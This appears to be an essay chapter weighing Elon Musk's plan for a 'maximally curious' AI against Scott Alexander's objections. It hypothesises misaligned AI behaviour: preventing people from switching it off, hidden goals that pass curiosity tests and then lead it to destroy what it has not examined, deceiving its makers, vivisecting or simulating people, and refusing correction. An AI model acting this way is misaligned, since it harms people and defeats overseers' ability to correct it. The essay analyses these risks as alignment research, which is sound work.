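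## Whether curiosity would give an AI reason to protect people

Bengio's Scientist AI would understand the world without having any goals in it. By contrast, Elon Musk has proposed an AI whose main goal would be to understand the universe, and which would look after people because it finds them interesting.

### Earth is more interesting than Mars

In 2023, when he had just started the AI company xAI, Elon Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that teaching an AI to be good might teach it to be the opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi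 effect, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi.

Alexander finds little evidence for the second worry, that training an AI to hold a value could make it flip to the opposite one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and he has never seen it flip and start praising Hitler. If the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because an AI trained to be curious could come to prefer something dull, like moon dust, to cities. The worry about whose morality to use is harder to dismiss, but curiosity has the same problem.

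Musk gave a fuller argument in early 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and exists, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. It will also want to understand where humanity is going, he argued, so it will want humanity to continue. Dwarkesh Patel, one of the interviewers, replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans sounded like three different goals. He said people try to understand the universe too, but don't try to expand the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead created protected zones for them.

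Musk returned to chimpanzees in an interview that the biographer Walter Isaacson recorded in August 2026 and released in October. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), a Chinese news report, Musk said that people could hardly expect to control digital intelligence if there were a million times more of it than biological intelligence. But he said it might have no more interest in ruling people than people have in managing the chimpanzees in a forest. He hoped that a curious AI would want to see humanity keep developing and settle several planets.

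The comparison with chimpanzees is less comforting than it sounds. Chimpanzees are endangered because people want the land and timber, not because anyone wants to rule them. Musk himself once used the comparison as a warning. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed all the others "into a very small habitat".

### Fascinated by life

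Schmidhuber has long made a similar prediction. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it, and most of them to move into space, where there is far more to build with than on Earth.

Under the Interesting World Hypothesis, a curious AI would keep people alive and also give them more freedom, so that its own surroundings stay stimulating.

Curiosity could give an AI some reason to protect people and their freedom. A prisoner choosing between two meals can provide at most 1 bit of information per meal on average, while someone choosing among sixteen can provide up to 4. A random-number generator could supply the same number of bits using fewer resources, but free people also invent things, argue and change their minds, and an AI might learn a lot from that.

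However, an AI that found free people fascinating would have reason to watch them constantly, read their diaries, and stop them from switching it off. The hypothesis supports only the freedoms that make people more interesting to the AI, and privacy makes them less interesting.

### Fruit flies

One of Alexander's objections is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A person can find a creature interesting without caring what happens to it. People can even be curious about their own misfortunes. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would still want to be there to see that outcome. Musk also calls himself very pro-human, so he isn't indifferent to what happens, but he evidently wants to watch whether or not it is good.

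Some kinds of curiosity require leaving the subject alone. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave in the wild stays at a distance, because handling them would change their behaviour. An AI that wanted to know how humanity would develop on its own would have a similar reason not to interfere.

But an AI can't answer every question by watching. If dog owners live longer than other people, an observer can't easily tell whether dogs improve people's health or healthier people are more likely to get dogs. The quickest way to find out would be to take a group of people, give dogs to a randomly chosen half and forbid the other half to have any. An AI that wants to understand what causes what will keep finding reasons to interfere in people's lives.

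Interest can also grow into concern. People who study an animal for years often become its defenders. But they were capable of sympathy before they started, and an AI that was only curious might not be, so its interest might never become concern.

### The other half as a control group

A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or want to see both. Alexander imagines it letting half of humanity flourish and making the other half suffer as a control group.

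Musk says it would be much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see it grow and prosper. That may be true, but it compares prosperity only with extinction, not with survival in misery. A defender could add that miserable people are less interesting than prosperous ones, who have time to write and debate operas. Frightened or starving people have few choices, and Harlow's infant monkeys stopped exploring altogether without their cloth mother.

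Even then, an AI that learned less from each additional example of the same thing would have reason to keep some people miserable. Suppose it controls ten towns. It learns 10 units of information from the first flourishing town, half as much from the second, a third as much from the third, and so on. Miserable towns follow the same pattern, starting at 4 units. Flourishing towns are two and a half times as interesting, but the AI learns most from seven flourishing towns and three miserable ones. It learns 33.3 units from that mix, compared with 29.3 if all ten towns flourish. It would let all ten flourish only if it learned less than 1 unit from the first miserable town, because 1 unit is what it learns from the tenth flourishing one.

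Musk has a theory that shows the same problem from the point of view of those being watched. He suggested on Cheeky Pint that our universe may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will switch it off if it gets boring. His other interviewer, John Collison, joked about being renewed for another season. But television series usually stay interesting by giving their characters trouble, so whoever runs the simulation might keep it going without protecting the people in it.

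### Happy rats

Scientists have occasionally created colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, Alexander writes, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats would struggle before they drowned. A curious AI might likewise lose interest in human happiness once it had learned what happens when people are happy.

Unlike rats, people keep producing new things. Someone who knew everything about the Europe of 1700 would still have been surprised by jazz. There may also be no way to learn what people will do next except to let them do it. In John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. If human history is like that, even a vastly more intelligent AI could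 not work out the outcome in advance.

This is probably the most persuasive argument for the proposal, but things can be unpredictable without being interesting. Nobody can predict the path of every molecule in a cup of tea, and few people would find those paths interesting. A critic who has read ten thousand thrillers may be unable to guess the murderer in the next one and still not care. Similarly, an AI could fail to predict next year's novels and still expect them to teach it nothing new about people. Schmidhuber also expects the AIs' fascination with life to last only until they understand it.

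The argument also shows only that the AI must let the process run. It could run on a computer.

### SimCity

Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles, and then simulate people in any situation. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have little beyond simple preferences about things like traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise them, run its simulations, lose interest, and take Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

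A careful AI might hesitate, because if it has misunderstood something about people, its simulated people will reflect the same mistake, and only real people can reveal it. The AI would also have the same reason to wait as the agent that put off clearing the wetland.

The AI might also give up very little by sparing people. Musk argues that eliminating humanity would gain it only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, while it would lose all the information associated with humanity and never see how people might have evolved. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI had already collected the rest, and if what it learned rose in proportion to its energy, humanity would be worth keeping as long as the AI learned at least half a billionth as much from it as from everything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own argument implies that the AI would then leave Earth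 alone.

Curiosity might not give an AI enough reason to protect everyone, especially before it leaves Earth. At that stage, Earth is its only source of energy, so people may be competing with it for everything it has. It also doesn't need eight billion people to check its simulations, and a few thousand in a reserve might be enough.

The simulations could also be a moral problem if the people in them can feel. The AI could repeat the experiment with the ten towns a trillion times, and curiosity alone would give it no reason to care whether the simulated people were suffering.

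### Lizard-people and better robots

People are surely more interesting than rocks, but an AI could make things that are more interesting than people. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, it might want to create a race of sentient lizard-people. The AI might also care about the wrong parts of us. If it found the way fingerprints form complex and interesting, but human food culture a boring result of a few taste receptors, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

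Patel put the same objection to Musk on Cheeky Pint, saying that humans are not as interesting as whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that scope matters as well as scale, and that a few more copies of the same robot would add less than humanity does. That is a good answer if the robots are identical, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. He supposed that the AI might still keep humans on Earth as one more variety, while the robots got their own star systems.

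Humanity has an advantage over anything an AI designs, because the AI knows what it put into its own designs but had no part in making humans. Humans are the product of billions of years of evolution, and they in turn produced the AI. If the AI loses the only example of that history, it can't rerun it. It therefore has a strong reason to keep good records of humanity. Its reason to keep people alive is weaker and depends on how much it thinks the records have missed.

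Musk doesn't always expect advanced minds to find people interesting. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview from December 2026, gives his guess about why aliens haven't visited. They may think we are too primitive, like people in a boat who see chimpanzees on an island and leave because there is nothing to talk about. If aliens could find us that uninteresting, a superintelligence could too.

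### Guatemala and Neptune

The objections so far assume that designers can give an AI the curiosity they intend. Alexander thinks they can't, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that is rewarded for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that it could be sure it knew everything there.

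The tests would miss this because both goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose there are 100 bits to learn about a place, and the AI has learned 60 of them. Its goal may be to learn as many bits as possible, or to leave as few as possible unknown. As long as it can only look, every bit it learns serves both goals equally, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour which one it has. Once it can destroy what it hasn't examined, an AI with the second goal can reduce the unknown to zero immediately, whereas an AI with the first would lose the chance to learn the other 40 bits.

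Alexander also suggests that an AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated. An AI that measured interest by complexity might replace people with random noise. A designer could avoid the second problem by rewarding information gain or compression progress instead. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be perfectly satisfied by something people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's encryption machine is an example for compression progress.

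Musk's first answer is to train AI against reality, because an AI can't get around the laws of physics. If it makes a mistake in a rocket design, the rocket blows up. His second is to have tools that can trace an AI's mistakes and attempted deceptions back to their origin, down to single neurons if necessary.

The first answer doesn't help much here. A working rocket shows that the AI understands rockets, but as Patel pointed out, an AI can be right about physics and still lie to people. He also mentioned scientists who discovered new physics under the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk replied that someone stuck in a system doesn't necessarily believe in it. That is true, but a physicist's discoveries still don't show what the physicist wants.

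The second answer is better. If engineers could read an AI's goals directly, they could tell the two kinds of curiosity apart before the AI was powerful enough to act on the difference. But tools for reading goals would help with any goal, so they are no reason to choose curiosity over another.

Alexander agrees that every AI company faces this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office, so companies can practise on today's models and fix what goes wrong before the stakes are high. A curious AI is less useful there, and if its makers asked it to help make AI safe, it might prefer to study insects. He also suspects that the goals closest to good curiosity, which training might produce by mistake, are unusually bad, since they might lead an AI to vivisect people.

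### Dinosaurs and homework

A critic on an online forum argues that human curiosity is inseparable from human values. For example, a child who can name forty dinosaurs may have no interest in history homework, and adults are often more curious about gossip among friends than about the electrons that let carbon form bonds, although life depends on the electrons. To make an AI curious in the human sense, its designers would have to reconcile the interests of very different people, turn the result into a training objective, and make sure that the AI adopted it. Giving an AI human values would require the same steps, and this is the problem Musk hoped to avoid.

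So the question of whose morality to use comes back as the question of whose curiosity to use.

Using a neutral measure such as compression progress avoids the choice, but it leaves out the extra weight that people give to faces and friends, as Looks pointed out. A person would probably score higher than a rock on such a measure, but nobody has shown that a person would score higher than a coral reef or a thunderstorm.

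A defender could reply that an AI only needs to find living, free people more interesting than anything it could put in their place. This is easier to achieve than an exact copy of human curiosity, and designers might be able to adjust the AI's measure of interest until it gave this result. But then people would be safe because the designers cared about them and chose the measure to protect them, and it would be simpler to build in that concern directly.

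Even an exact copy of human curiosity might not be safe. People seem to find conflict more interesting than harmony, judging by their fiction. The same critic suggests that an AI with human tastes might leave people in poverty to see what they do when desperate, or stop ageing for only a few people to see what happens to a society with an immortal elite.

### Curiosity as one value among several

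A more modest proposal is to make curiosity one of several things an AI cares about. Alexander would accept this, since he calls understanding the universe a very admirable goal and objects only to making it the whole plan.

Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. In December 2026, he suggested that an AI could aim for the greatest possible freedom of action for humanity as a whole, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview in which he discussed aliens. This goal protects people's freedom better than the Interesting World Hypothesis does, because boring people would be free too. It would still need a rule about how freedom is distributed, since an AI could raise the total by giving some people a great deal and others very little.

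The other values would have to protect people the AI no longer found interesting, and rule out some ways of learning about them. If designers gave human welfare a fixed weight relative to information, that protection would eventually fail as the AI's experiments became more informative. Suppose an experiment would teach the AI 500 units of information and reduce people's welfare by 10 units. If the AI counts each unit of welfare as equal to 20 units of information, the harm counts for only 200, so the experiment goes ahead. Raising the weight to 60 would stop it, but not a later experiment that did the same harm and taught the AI 5,000 units.

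A firm limit doesn't fail in this way. Human research already has such limits, and an ethics committee won't approve a lethal experiment just because the results would be fascinating. But limits are hard to write for an AI, since almost everything it does carries a small risk to someone. One forum contributor suggested that a curious AI should never spend more than 1 per cent of its resources on a single project, but didn't know how to define a single project.

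The AI would also have to let people correct it. Alexander imagines Musk building an AI to follow his orders and then ordering it to be as curious as possible. If it starts vivisecting people, Musk can tell it to stop, and it will. If Musk instead makes curiosity its basic goal from the start, it has no reason to listen. Musk doubts that anyone will be able to give orders to something vastly more intelligent than humans. If he is right, the first goal may be permanent, which is a reason to choose it much more carefully.

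Alexander does share Musk's dislike of locking an AI into its makers' current moral beliefs. He hopes that AI could eventually start from good moral ideas, notice where they conflict and improve on them, as people who believed in kindness and freedom came to see that slavery contradicted both. Curiosity might help, because an AI that enjoyed discovering its mistakes would have a reason to look for them.

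Curiosity might also keep a well-meaning AI from settling on Yudkowsky's single perfect day and repeating it forever. If all its other values failed, a curious AI would still have some reason to keep people around, while the superintelligence that only wanted cheesecake would have none. That is an advantage only if the people it kept would rather be alive, and if Alexander is right about the vivisection, some of them might rather be dead.
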